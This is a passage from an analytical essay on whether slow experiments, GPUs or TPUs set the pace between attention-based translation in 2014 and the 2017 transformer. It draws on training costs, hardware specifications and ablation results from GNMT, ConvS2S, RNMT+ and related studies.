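The raters saw no improvement from the extra stage, and Google left it out of its experiments on production data. The paper's headline claim, that GNMT reduced translation errors by 60% compared with the old system, comes from those experiments. The figure is the share of the gap between phrase-based and human translation scores that GNMT closed. From Chinese to English, for example, the phrase-based system scored 3.694, GNMT 4.263 and human translators 4.636, so GNMT closed 0.569 of a gap of 0.942, or 60%. For the other five language pairs, the share was between 58% and 87%. The sentences were fairly simple ones from Wikipedia and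 news sites, and the raters saw each in isolation.

Wu and colleagues averaged their main scores over eight training runs. Each English-French run took 576 GPU-days, so the score of 38.95 required about 4,600 GPU-days, or more than twelve years on one GPU. They also tried five other vocabularies on the same data. A university group with a few GPUs could not check GNMT's results or try out changes at that size.

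### A survey of recurrent designs

The largest published set of translation experiments from this period came out in March 2017, three months before the transformer. In *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures*, Britz, Goldie and colleagues (2017) used more than 250,000 GPU-hours at Google Brain on several hundred runs. They started from a simple English-German GRU encoder-decoder with attention, two layers on each side and 512 units per layer. They changed one setting at a time and trained each version four times from different random starting weights, using eight parallel workers per run.

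A laboratory with one eight-GPU machine would have needed about 43 months to repeat the study's 250,000 GPU-hours of experiments. That is ten months longer than the time between Bahdanau's attention paper and the transformer paper.

These are some of their average scores on the 2013 test set, with the standard deviation over the four runs:

| Version | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 21.78 ± 0.05 |
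| LSTM units in place of GRUs | 22.22 ± 0.08 |
| Decoder without gates | 15.38 ± 0.28 |
| Four decoder layers | 22.37 ± 0.10 |
| Eight decoder layers | 1.42 ± 0.23 |
| Eight encoder layers with residual connections | 19.23 ± 1.96 |
| No attention (better of two versions) | 11.57 ± 0.30 |
| Dot-product attention, vectors of 1,024 numbers | 18.22 ± 0.03 |
| Bahdanau's attention, vectors of about the same size | 22.10 ± 0.18 |

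Most settings made little difference. Word vectors of 128 numbers did almost as well as vectors of 2,048 and trained nearly twice as fast. A good beam search mattered as much as most design choices, adding more than one point over taking the most probable word each time. Deep models trained unreliably. Of the four runs with eight encoder layers and residual connections, only one trained successfully, and it scored 21.97. A group with the computing power for only one run of that design would most likely have concluded that it did not work.

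The standard deviations also affect how many runs it takes to confirm a small improvement. When runs of one design have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, as several of these did, the difference between two four-run averages is uncertain by about 0.2, so eight runs are too few to confirm a gain of 0.2. Many of the choices that made up the transformer were worth a few tenths of a point each. A group would have needed dozens of runs to be sure of them, and groups without enough GPUs for that had to guess which choices helped.

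Britz and colleagues combined their best settings into a model that scored 22.19 on WMT 2014, 2.4 points below GNMT. All of their several hundred runs kept a recurrent encoder and decoder. They came closest to questioning recurrence when they tested a decoder without gates. They suspected that the decoder hardly needed its own memory because attention supplied the source at every step, but without gates the score dropped by more than six points. They knew about alternatives to recurrence, since their comparison table includes Facebook's convolutional encoder.

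They explained that researchers in image recognition routinely test large numbers of settings, but that doing so in translation would be "prohibitively expensive," which limited researchers to "well-established architectures." By this explanation, the doubts about self-attention were a consequence of slow experiments. Suppose an unfamiliar design has a one-in-twenty chance of working each time someone builds a version of it. Success then takes twenty attempts on average, which is 200 days at ten days per attempt, or ten days at 12 hours per attempt. A researcher facing 200 days will sensibly spend them on small changes to something that already works.

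But the study also weakens the case that experiments limited progress, at least inside Google. Its computing budget was enough to train the base transformer about 2,600 times on P100s, or several hundred times on much slower chips. A few percent of that would have been enough for a serious attempt at translation without recurrence. The group had plenty of computation by the standards of the time and chose to use all of it on recurrent models.

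### How the transformer project went

The fullest account of the Google project is Steven Levy's *8 Google Employees Invented Modern AI. Here’s the Inside Story* (Wired, March 2024). Levy interviewed all eight of the paper's authors.

After the 2016 entailment paper, whose experiments used only tiny amounts of text, Jakob Uszkoreit looked for people to develop self-attention further. Over lunch that year, he suggested it to Illia Polosukhin, who worked on answering questions typed into Google's search box. Polosukhin needed a fast model that used little compute, because a search page has only milliseconds to respond. Ashish Vaswani, who had a doctorate in machine translation and was looking for a big project at Google Brain, heard about the idea and joined them. The three wrote a design document called "Transformers: Iterative Self-Attention and Processing for Various Tasks."

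Polosukhin left Google in early 2017 to start a company, and others took his place. Niki Parmar had been working with Uszkoreit on model variants for search. Llion Jones, whom Polosukhin had managed, heard about self-attention from Mat Kelcey, the colleague who later doubted that the transformer would work. Kaiser and his intern, Aidan Gomez, decided to merge their own project with this one.

Uszkoreit told Levy that the first self-attention models translated about as well as the best alternatives to LSTMs, presumably the convolutional models, but that compared with LSTMs themselves "it wasn't better." The team was stuck at that level until Noam Shazeer walked past Kaiser's desk, overheard Vaswani and Parmar talking about self-attention, and decided to help. He wrote his own version of the code from the basic idea, occasionally asking Kaiser a question, and his model worked much better.

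The contribution note in Vaswani and colleagues assigns credit somewhat differently from Levy's article, tracing much of the improvement to tensor2tensor, which Kaiser and Gomez spent "countless long days" building. Jones was responsible for the earlier code, and Parmar tuned and tested "countless model variants" in both codebases. The note and the article may be describing the same rewrite. In both accounts, the same general idea, with better code and a few additions from Shazeer, went from matching the alternatives to beating them all.

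The team then rushed to meet the 19 May 2017 submission deadline for the year's main machine-learning conference. Gomez told Levy that they tried every combination of tricks and modules, taking parts out and replacing them, in what he called "extremely high-paced, iterative trial and error." Some of the surprises were bugs, as when the model behaved oddly because they had not masked the later words properly. They submitted the paper two minutes before the deadline, about five minutes after the English-French result came in, which may partly explain why that score differs between versions.

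Short training runs made fast experiment cycles possible. In the 138 days from New Year to 19 May 2017, one eight-GPU machine could have trained 276 base transformers one after another. In the same time, the 2014 Google machine could have trained 13 of its LSTMs, and a single M40 could have trained seven German ConvS2S models. Vaswani and colleagues report about fifteen variants of the base model in their ablations, roughly a week of training on one eight-GPU machine. With 18-day runs, the same set would have taken five weeks even on eight GPUs working in parallel, and a masking bug could have gone unnoticed for more than two weeks.

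### Months or years?

The transformer project took only months, which is a problem for this case. The Financial Times article *Transformers the Google scientists who pioneered an AI revolution* describes a "months-long collaboration in 2017." Levy places the lunch with Polosukhin after the entailment paper of June 2016, so between five and eleven months passed from the lunch to submission. For at least 22 of the 33 months, then, nobody at Google had started to build a translation transformer, and so could not have been waiting for one to finish training.

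Those who think experiments set the pace reply that by 2017 other people's runs had already settled many of the team's choices. The 32,000 word pieces for English-French follow GNMT, and the vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens for English-German matches the one that Britz and colleagues used. Britz and colleagues also compared attention functions, and Vaswani and colleagues cite that comparison when they explain why they divide dot products by $\sqrt{d_k}$. Dot-product attention had done nearly as well as Bahdanau's version with vectors of 512 numbers or fewer, but at 1,024 it had lost almost four BLEU points. The Google team could read this in March 2017 and correct for it without first training a model that failed.

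The borrowed results don't account for years of necessary waiting, though. The finding about large vectors rests on eight runs out of several hundred, from the two versions at that size. A team unaware of it could have run into the same problem and fixed it within a few weeks. Better vocabularies helped recurrent models too.

The people involved give the reply stronger support. Neither a shortage of ideas nor slow runs easily explains the plateau, since the team already had the design document and had spent months on self-attention, which trained quickly. The team seems to have lacked somebody who knew how to make a new kind of network train. Shazeer had been working on deep learning for five years and had just finished the mixture-of-experts model, which took about as much computation to train as GNMT. Kaiser had trained hundreds of Neural GPUs, most of which failed, and had worked on GNMT.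 Uszkoreit told Levy that ideas like self-attention need careful implementation by a small number of experienced "magicians" before they "show any signs of life."

That kind of skill comes from running many experiments and seeing most of them fail, and in those years only a few places offered that experience. This helps explain why a Google team developed the transformer first. It doesn't show that the experience took until 2017 to build up, because Shazeer joined the team by chance after overhearing a conversation in a corridor. If he had overheard a similar conversation a year earlier, he would have had slower chips and a little less practice, but most of the same knowledge.

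## The case that GPUs and TPUs set the pace

A year earlier, Shazeer would have trained on K80s or M40s instead of P100s. People who think hardware set the pace consider that difference more important than anything he knew. A researcher can think of a design years before any affordable chip can train a version large enough to show its value. Once several designs are large enough to compare, researchers tend to keep the ones that train fastest, which depends on the kind of arithmetic the chips do well. GPUs are best at multiplying large matrices, and nearly all of the transformer's computation is matrix multiplication.

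The best testimony for this view comes from Bahdanau. In the email that Karpathy published, Bahdanau called attention "a nearly obvious idea that was waiting for GPUs to be fast enough" for people to take deep learning seriously. But he was explaining why attention appeared in 2014, so the wait he describes ended just as the thirty-three months began. Extending his explanation to 2017 requires a further claim, which he doesn't make, that a deep stack of attention layers wasn't practical until the next generation of chips.

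### The hardware lottery

The general argument comes from Hooker's essay *The Hardware Lottery* (2020). A research idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals.

Hooker's main example is deep neural networks. Backpropagation and convolutional networks both existed by 1989, and she blames much of the long wait for their acceptance on CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers. A CPU moves data to and from memory through a narrow channel, which makes it slow at multiplying large matrices. GPUs, built for video games, turned out to be far better at it. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another group did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

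Hooker also gives an example of an idea that hardware may have held back. Capsule networks, an image-recognition design that Google researchers published in 2017, use some operations that are not matrix multiplications. They run reasonably well on CPUs but very slowly on GPUs and TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks. Nobody knows whether capsule networks would have done well on chips that suited them better, and Hooker concedes that such counterfactuals are hard to settle.

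She does not discuss the transformer, but her definition fits its success in translation fairly well. When Chen, Firat and colleagues gave an LSTM the transformer's other parts in 2018, it translated about as well as the transformer did. Much of the transformer's remaining advantage was therefore that it trained quickly on GPUs. Her definition fits less well in language modelling, where Kaplan and colleagues found that transformers made better use of long contexts. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about the present. If companies optimise their chips for transformers, researchers may neglect designs such as text diffusion that could be better in the long run but lack efficient hardware.

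The match between the transformer and its chips was also luck, as the word "lottery" implies. Hooker estimates that a new chip takes two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to produce. NVIDIA announced the P100 in April 2016, so on that schedule it would have started work on the chip in 2013 or early 2014, before Bahdanau's paper.

The hardware lottery is an explanation of which design wins, but the disputed question is why the transformer arrived when it did. Hardware can explain the timing only if chips changed between 2014 and 2017 in a way that made a network without recurrence newly practical.

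### GPUs from the K40 to the V100

The table lists NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs in order. A teraFLOP is a trillion FLOPs. The speeds are the sustained-speed estimates that Vaswani and colleagues used, except for the V100, which came too late for their paper.

| GPU | Announced | Memory | Arithmetic units | Speed, teraFLOP per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K40 | November 2013 | 12 GB | 2,880 | 3.7 |
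| K80, each of its two chips | November 2014 | 12 GB | 2,496 | 2.8 |
| M40 | November 2015 | 12 GB | 3,072 | 6.0 |
| P100 | April 2016 | 16 GB | 3,584 | 9.5 |
| V100 | May 2017 | 16 GB | 5,120 | 15 (NVIDIA's peak figure) |

The K80 looks like a step backward because the card has two chips, and 2.8 teraflops is the speed of one. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) gives the same figure as the peak for a single K80 chip at its normal clock rate. The card could reach 8.7 teraflops with both chips running at a faster "boost" setting, but Google left boost off in its servers because it would have had to provide the extra power and cooling all the time.

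The speed of one GPU therefore rose about 2.6 times between the K40, the best of these on sale in September 2014, and the P100. The 96 K80 chips that trained GNMT could do about 269 teraFLOP per second across twelve machines. By 2017, a single machine with eight P100s could do 76, more than a quarter as much.

The dates also fit the hardware explanation. Machines with eight P100s began shipping in mid-2016, the year of Uszkoreit's lunch with Polosukhin. Google was short of computing power for training. When it announced its second TPU in May 2017, it wrote that progress with readily available hardware hadn't been enough for its needs, and that many leading researchers elsewhere had nowhere near the computing power they wanted.

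Vaswani and colleagues also use these speeds to estimate the compute used in training, multiplying the training time by the number of GPUs and the speed of each. For the base transformer, that is 43,200 seconds × 8 GPUs × 9.5 trillion FLOPs per second, or 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. The same method gives 2.3 × 10¹⁹ for GNMT on English-German, seven times as much. These figures count the arithmetic the chips could have done in that time, even if they were idle for part of it. The sevenfold gap therefore reflects both the transformer's smaller amount of arithmetic and its better use of the chips.

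### Theano, TensorFlow and libraries for GPUs

Hooker argues that software also helps determine which research ideas succeed. Until the mid-1990s most AI researchers worked in LISP and Prolog, programming languages that suited logical rules but made neural networks awkward to write. Specialised tools for neural networks became common only in the 2000s.

Yoshua Bengio's laboratory in Montreal developed one of those tools, Theano. A researcher wrote a network as formulas in Python, and Theano derived the gradients for backpropagation and generated code for the GPU. The Montreal group used it for its translation models in 2014. Google ran its LSTM that year on its own C++ code, and the Stanford group wrote its attention models in MATLAB. Each group had to make its own tools fast, and a trick in one group's code was hard to copy into another's.

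Google released TensorFlow, which does much the same job as Theano, to the public in November 2015. Jouppi and colleagues report that the TensorFlow programs for six of Google's production networks took only 100 to 1,500 lines each. Wu and colleagues trained GNMT with TensorFlow, and tensor2tensor, the library in which the transformer team made much of its progress, is built on it. TensorFlow, the team's main tool, was therefore public nineteen months before the transformer paper.

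NVIDIA's cuDNN library supplies fast GPU code for common layers. It included convolution from its first release in September 2014, but LSTMs and GRUs only from 2016. For the first half of the period, anyone who wanted a fast recurrent layer had to write one. Even the 2016 code was of limited use in translation, because it runs a layer from the first word to the last in one call, and Bahdanau's decoder has to stop after every word to compute attention.

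Library support did not decide which design researchers chose. Convolutions had good support in 2014, but researchers kept translating with recurrent networks and put up with the slow code. Self-attention needed little from cuDNN because it consists mostly of matrix multiplication, which NVIDIA's libraries had done well since 2007. The software missing for a transformer was the kind that lets people change a design and train it the same day, which brings the hardware explanation close to the explanation that slow experiments set the pace.

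### What Google used its TPUs for

Popular accounts sometimes tie the transformer to TPUs, because Google created both. The chronology makes a direct link unlikely.

Google's first TPU could only run networks that were already trained, and the company bought GPUs for training. According to Jouppi and colleagues, the project began after a 2013 projection that three minutes of voice search a day per user would force Google to double its data centres. Google designed, built and deployed the chip in fifteen months. The TPU gets its speed from 65,536 units that multiply 8-bit integers. That precision is usually enough to run a trained network, but training changes each weight by tiny amounts that 8-bit numbers would round away.

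GNMT followed that division of labour. Wu and colleagues trained it on K80s with full-precision numbers. They then compared three ways of running the trained model on 6,003 English sentences to be translated into French:

| Hardware | Time | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Two CPUs | 1,322 seconds | 31.20 |
| One K80 GPU | 3,028 seconds | 31.20 |
| One TPU, with help from the CPUs | 384 seconds | 31.21 |

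The GPU was slower than the CPUs partly because beam search had to move data between the two at every word. Google used TPUs for the public translation service, while the researchers scored their experimental models on CPUs. Wu and colleagues ran the LSTM layers' matrix multiplications on the TPU but left the attention calculations on the CPU, so Google's first neural-network chip was no reason to build a model out of attention.

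The TPU affected how Google trained GNMT. Wu and colleagues describe their method as tailored to the hardware available at Google. During training, they clipped some values in the LSTMs to a range that narrowed from ±8 to ±1, so that the values would stay accurate when converted to 8 and 16 bits. The clipping didn't change the network's layout, and the loss was slightly lower with it.

The second TPU could train networks as well as run them. Feldman (2017), in *Google Reveals Major Upgrade and Expanded Role for TPU*, reported the announcement on 18 May, the day before the transformer team's submission deadline. Each device delivered up to 180 teraFLOP per second. Google said that a large translation model that had taken a full day to train on 32 of the best GPUs now took an afternoon on eight of the new devices. Researchers outside Google had to wait until February 2018 for the rental service,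 which was limited to one TPU per user, according to TOP500's *Google Offers Glimpse of Third Generation TPU Processor*.

Google must have been training translation models on its new TPUs before May 2017, so people on the transformer team may have known that hardware built for large matrix multiplications was on its way. But Vaswani and colleagues trained the published models on eight P100 GPUs and never mention TPUs. The closest any of them came in writing that year to linking the design to the hardware was an August blog post. Uszkoreit wrote there that recurrent networks have trouble making full use of TPUs and GPUs, and that the transformer is a much better fit for modern hardware. That explains why the transformer trains quickly, but he doesn't write that the team chose the design for that reason. Still, it would be strange if speed had played no part, since Polosukhin joined because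 he needed a fast model.

### Recurrent networks also gained from new chips

Every new GPU also sped up LSTMs. If recurrent networks gained as much as the alternatives did, faster chips gave researchers no new reason to drop recurrence.

The reply is that recurrent networks used parallel chips poorly, and figures from Jouppi and colleagues seem to support this strongly. They measured six production networks, two of each type, on one K80 chip and one TPU, with a CPU as the baseline. One of the LSTMs was part of GNMT.

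| Network type | K80 speed relative to CPU | TPU speed relative to CPU | Share of the TPU's peak speed reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.4 and 1.2 | 3.5 and 1.2 | 4% and 3% |
| Convolutional | 1.6 and 2.7 | 40.3 and 71.0 | 93% and 15% |
| Plain feed-forward | 2.5 and 0.3 | 41.0 and 18.5 | 13% and 11% |

The LSTMs benefited by far the least from the TPU, and one of them ran faster on a CPU than on the GPU. The TPU spent about 60% of its time on the LSTMs waiting for weights from memory. It also waited about half the time on the feed-forward networks, which have no recurrence, so having to compute steps in order can't be the whole problem. The wait depends on how much arithmetic the chip does with each weight before it needs the next one. A convolutional layer applies the same few weights at every position in an image, so the TPU waits much less.

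The transformer had a similar advantage in training, because larger matrix multiplications keep more of a GPU's units busy. Each of the eight GPUs that trained it handled about 3,100 source tokens per step, and a feed-forward matrix in the encoder multiplied a table with one row for each of those tokens. At each word position, GNMT's LSTM matrices multiplied a table of only 128 rows, one for each sentence in the batch.

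But the measurements come from running trained networks for users who expect an answer within milliseconds. That limit forced Google to process small batches, which held the K80 to 37% of its maximum speed on one feed-forward network. During training, no user is waiting, so researchers can fill the GPU with a large batch. The gap was much smaller in the best comparison from training, Facebook's 2016 tests, where the model with a convolutional encoder processed only about one and a half times as many words per second as the LSTM.

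The way GPUs improved also weakens the reply. A chip can get faster by having more arithmetic units or by running them at a higher clock rate. Extra units help an LSTM only if each step has enough work to use them, while a higher clock rate shortens every step. From the K40 to the P100, the number of units grew by about a quarter and the clock rate by about three-quarters. Memory bandwidth, which Jouppi and colleagues found to be the main limit on LSTMs in the TPU, rose from 288 to 732 GB per second. An LSTM should have received most of the benefit of moving to a P100, so the newer chip probably did little to favor attention over LSTMs.

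The V100 favoured large matrix multiplication more than the P100 did, with 43% more processing units and special circuits for multiplying matrices at reduced precision. Electronic Design's *A Year Later, Google Reveals Its Second Tensor Processing Unit* puts the circuits' speed at 120 trillion operations per second and NVIDIA's spending on the chip at $3 billion. NVIDIA announced the V100 on 10 May 2017, nine days before the transformer team's deadline. The chips that most favoured large matrix multiplication therefore helped the transformer spread but had no part in the published experiments.

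Hardware fit also can't explain why attention, rather than convolution, replaced recurrence. Convolution is just as parallel in training, and chip designers in 2016 cared far more about it than about attention. Jouppi and colleagues complain that all nine papers on neural-network accelerators at that year's leading computer-architecture conference dealt with convolutional networks, which made up only about 5% of the workload on Google's TPUs. Someone predicting the next translation model from hardware alone would have picked ConvS2S, and that prediction looked right for about five weeks in 2017, until the transformer appeared.

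## Would a transformer have worked on the hardware of 2014?

The hardware explanation holds only if the transformer was impractical on the chips researchers had when attention appeared. Those chips might have been too slow to train one, or able to train only models too small to look better than an LSTM. The training times that Vaswani and colleagues published can be used to check the first possibility, and experiments since 2017 can be used to check the second.

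### What each model cost to train

Vaswani and colleagues estimated the training compute of both their own and rival systems by multiplying training time by the number of GPUs and the sustained speed of each. ConvS2S, for example, trained on English-German for 18.5 days on one M40 at 6.0 teraFLOP per second, which gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs.

| System | English-German, FLOPs | English-French, FLOPs |
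|---|---|---|
| ConvS2S | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Mixture-of-experts model | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| GNMT | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S, ensemble | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| GNMT, ensemble | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer, base | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

On English-German, the base transformer beat every earlier system at a third of the cost of one ConvS2S, the cheapest of them.

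The GPUs did less arithmetic than these figures imply. Chen and colleagues, who combined an LSTM with the transformer's other parts in 2018, counted 6.2 billion FLOPs for one pass of a base transformer over a sentence pair with 50 tokens on each side. Backpropagation adds roughly twice that, so training takes about 19 billion FLOPs per pair. The 2017 run processed 2.5 billion source tokens, equivalent to 50 million such pairs, which would take about 0.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. The P100s therefore did a little under 30% of the estimated arithmetic.

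The 2017 run was also short. Chen and colleagues retrained the main designs on P100s in one software framework and let each run until its scores stopped rising. The base transformer then needed 17 hours on 16 GPUs, or 9.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs by the same method, nearly three times the published figure. ConvS2S needed 20 hours on 32 GPUs, or 2.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, more than twice its published figure. The transformer still needed less computation than ConvS2S, by a factor of 2.4 rather than 2.9.

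### The same runs on eight K40s

A machine with eight K40s, the best chips on sale in September 2014, sustains 29.6 teraFLOP per second. Dividing the number of operations in each training run by that speed gives the time it would have taken in 2014, if the older chips were as busy as the newer ones.

| English-German run | Eight K40s | One K40 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, base, as published | 31 hours | 10 days |
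| Transformer, base, trained until scores stop rising | 3.6 days | 29 days |
| Transformer, big, as published | 9 days | 72 days |
| ConvS2S | 3.8 days | 30 days |
| GNMT | 9 days | 72 days |

Google was already using this much compute in 2014. Sutskever and colleagues trained each of their LSTMs for about ten days on eight GPUs. They don't name the chip, but if it was the K40, each LSTM took 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, slightly more than the big transformer. In those ten days the same machine could have trained almost eight base transformers. The two models also processed similar amounts of text during training, 4.9 billion words for the LSTM and about 5 billion tokens for the base transformer.

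One of those LSTMs scored 30.6 on English-French. The base transformer scored 38.1 on the same test, above the 37.0 that Sutskever and colleagues measured for the best system of WMT 2014. So 31 hours of training on a machine that Google owned in 2014 could plausibly have produced that year's best machine translations into French. Some of the gap between the LSTM and the transformer comes from the transformer's vocabulary of word pieces, its training on three times as many sentence pairs, and differences in scoring scripts. But the sentence pairs were public in 2014, and splitting words doesn't require a faster chip.

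If Google's GPUs were older than the K40, the published base run would have taken longer, but it would have reached ten days only if the chips were about an eighth as fast as a K40. If the K40s had been only half as efficient as the P100s, the run would have taken 62 hours.

### Memory, batches and software

Training the base transformer takes around 4 GB of memory per GPU, which is a third of the 12 GB on a K40 and a quarter of the 16 GB on a P100. Each of the eight GPUs handled about 3,100 source tokens and 3,100 target tokens per step. For each of the model's 65 million weights, the GPU stores the weight, its gradient and the two running averages that Adam needs, at four bytes each, or 1.0 GB in total. Backpropagation also needs the intermediate results of every layer, roughly 100,000 numbers for each source token and its matching target token, or about 1.3 GB. The scores for 37,000 vocabulary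 entries at every target position take another half a gigabyte, and software often keeps two or three copies of them.

The same rough estimate for the big transformer gives 7 or 8 GB, which is tighter but still fits. A group that ran out of memory could have split each batch in half, processed the halves in turn and added up their gradients before updating the weights, with no extra arithmetic.

The eight GPUs also have to combine their gradients after every step. For the base model, each GPU sends about 260 MB, which takes about 0.05 seconds at 5 GB per second, a modest rate for the links inside a server of that time. By comparison, a training step that took 0.4 seconds on P100s would take about one second on K40s.

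Software was a handicap, since TensorFlow was more than a year away, but it probably would not have hurt a transformer more than an LSTM. Sutskever and colleagues had to split each LSTM over eight GPUs. A base transformer fits on one GPU, so each GPU can hold a complete copy and process its own sentences, and that program is simpler to write.

The missing pieces in 2014 were mostly parts of the design. Chen and colleagues found that, without layer normalisation, both a big transformer and their best LSTM produced infinite or undefined numbers and stopped training. They think other changes could have rescued both networks. They saw this failure on P100s, and it would have come sooner on a faster chip.

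### The claim that transformers pay only at large scale

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) classify the transformer as a compute-dependent advance, meaning one that brings little benefit, or does harm, at a baseline amount of computation and large benefits at higher amounts. By their account, a chip could be fast enough to train a transformer but too slow to train one large enough to show those benefits. Each self-attention layer compares every token with every other, and they consider this overhead impractical when compute is low. They cite a 2021 study of speech models by Droppo and Elibol for the finding that LSTMs are more efficient at small scale.

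If this is right about translation, it strongly supports the hardware explanation, because someone who had thought of the transformer in 2014 would have built a small one, seen no gain and given up. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), which Josephson co-authored, applies the argument to the future. It argues that if the largest advances need a lot of compute to develop and validate, AI systems that improve their own algorithms will run into the same limit.

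Self-attention requires some multiplications whose number grows with the square of sentence length. For a 30-token sentence, these make up only about 1% of the multiplications in an encoder layer, and translation systems in 2014 generally worked on one sentence at a time.

Sanderson and colleagues estimate from the 2017 table of training compute that the transformer was worth a 20- to 50-fold increase in compute. The lower figure compares the base transformer with a system that took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs to train. They describe it as the best earlier model for English-French, but in the table that number belongs to the ConvS2S ensemble for English-German. The upper figure compares the big transformer with the ConvS2S ensemble for English-French. Both comparisons set one transformer against an ensemble of eight networks. Against single networks, the factor is three to seven.

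The same table is also poor evidence that the benefit appears only at high compute. The run with the best ratio of quality to compute is the one that used the least, about an eighth of what Google probably used to train a single LSTM in 2014.

Their own experiments don't settle the matter, because they include no recurrent network. Josephson describes the test model as a GPT-2, which is a transformer, cut down to about 165 million weights. The group added or removed smaller improvements, such as layer normalisation and a newer way of encoding positions. He says the classifications are based partly on the literature and not on tests at several scales. The classification of the transformer is based entirely on the literature.

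### Small translation networks

Vaswani and colleagues tried vectors as small as 256 numbers, in a network with 28 million weights that does less than half the arithmetic of the base model. That network would have trained on one K40 in roughly four or five days, about as long as the Montreal group spent on an attention model in 2014. It scored 1.3 points below the base model on the development set. If the gap was similar on the main test, it would have scored about 26 on English-German, where the best single network of 2015, from Stanford, reached 20.9.

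That comparison mixes self-attention with three years of other improvements. Domhan, then at Amazon, separated them in 2018 by building recurrent, convolutional and self-attention networks in one toolkit, where he could change one component and keep the rest the same. Each network had six encoder layers and six decoder layers, and he trained nearly all of them three times from different random starting weights. He used 5.9 million English-German sentence pairs from WMT 2017 and a smaller set of about 200,000 pairs from transcribed talks. His networks were small, with vectors of 256 numbers on the larger set and 512 on the smaller.

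He started from a plain recurrent network with a single attention layer and moved it towards the transformer one step at a time:

| Network | 5.9 million pairs, BLEU | 200,000 pairs, BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent network | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Several attention heads | 24.4 | 23.7 |
| Position vectors | 24.1 | 23.9 |
| Layer normalisation | 24.0 | 23.7 |
| Attention to the source in every decoder layer | 25.5 | 24.4 |
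| Feed-forward part after each layer | 26.7 | 25.1 |
| Transformer | 27.6 | 25.4 |
| Standard recurrent network with input feeding | 25.5 | 23.2 |

Each row down to the feed-forward part includes the changes from the rows above it. The last recurrent network in that sequence is a transformer with an LSTM in place of every self-attention layer.

The complete transformer was about two points ahead of the standard recurrent design on both data sets, and runs differed by 0.2 or less. Its advantage was therefore visible in small networks and on a data set that one K40 could have processed quickly. This is strong evidence that a researcher in 2014 would not have needed 2017 chips to notice it.

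The evidence about self-attention itself is weaker. On the larger data set, the transformer scored 3.8 BLEU points higher than the plain recurrent network, with 0.9 coming from replacing recurrence with self-attention and 2.9 from the other parts. On the smaller data set, self-attention added 0.3, about the size of the run-to-run variation. Someone who put self-attention into an otherwise ordinary network in 2014, trained it on a small corpus and looked only at BLEU might well have seen no improvement. This is the strongest argument from scale that the translation evidence supports. Even so, the larger data set had 5.9 million sentence pairs, less than half of what Google used in 2014.

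A cautious group could also have replaced only the encoder in Bahdanau's network with a self-attention encoder, keeping the recurrent decoder that researchers already knew how to train. In Domhan's tests, a self-attention encoder with a recurrent decoder scored 27.4, against 27.6 for the full transformer. Chen and colleagues found the same with larger networks on English-French, where a transformer encoder with an LSTM decoder scored 41.1 and the reverse arrangement scored 39.9.

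### What a good recurrent network costs

Chen and colleagues went further than Domhan and tuned an LSTM as carefully as others had tuned the transformer. Their network, RNMT+, has six bidirectional LSTM layers in the encoder and eight LSTM layers in the decoder, all with 1,024 units. They warmed up the learning rate and discarded any training step whose gradient was far larger than usual. Their GPUs updated the weights together, whereas GNMT's had done so independently. Switching back to GNMT's method lowered the English-French score by 1.3 BLEU points.

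These are their English-German results. The last column converts the P100 time to eight K40s as before.

| Network | BLEU | P100s | Hours | Days on eight K40s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvS2S | 25.01 | 32 | 20 | 8.6 |
| Transformer, base | 27.26 | 16 | 17 | 3.6 |
| Transformer, big | 27.94 | 16 | 48 | 10 |
| RNMT+ | 28.49 | 32 | 40 | 17 |

RNMT+, the LSTM model, scored half a point higher than the big transformer, but each score is an average over part of a single training run, so the scores don't show how much a second run would differ. RNMT+ also used 1.7 times as much GPU time. It does about 10% less arithmetic per sentence, but each GPU processed only 30 sentence pairs per second, against 50 for the transformer. Each GPU therefore did nearly twice as much arithmetic per second with the transformer.

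A factor of two is a good reason to prefer the transformer, but that advantage existed before the P100. It was probably somewhat smaller in 2014, because a K40 has fewer units for an LSTM's small steps to leave idle, but computing time was also scarcer. On eight K40s, a group could have trained a 27-point German transformer in under four days, or a recurrent network that scored one point higher in 17 days.

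### How the gap grows

Language modelling gives a cleaner measurement across scales, and the gap there is much larger. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained LSTMs and transformers of roughly 2 to 29 million weights on web text at MIT. They gave each family its own learning-rate search and then fitted a curve to the best result at each amount of compute:

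$$L - 1.9 = A \cdot C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $C$ is the training compute in FLOPs. The loss $L$ is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token, and 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model can get below. The value of $\alpha$ is 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows.

To reach a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, and to reach 4.4 it needed 29 times as much. Extending the curves to the compute of 2017 gives a ratio of about 77. The curves have exponents of 0.067 and 0.093, so this ratio grows as the LSTM's compute raised to the power 1 − 0.067/0.093, or 0.28. It roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute.

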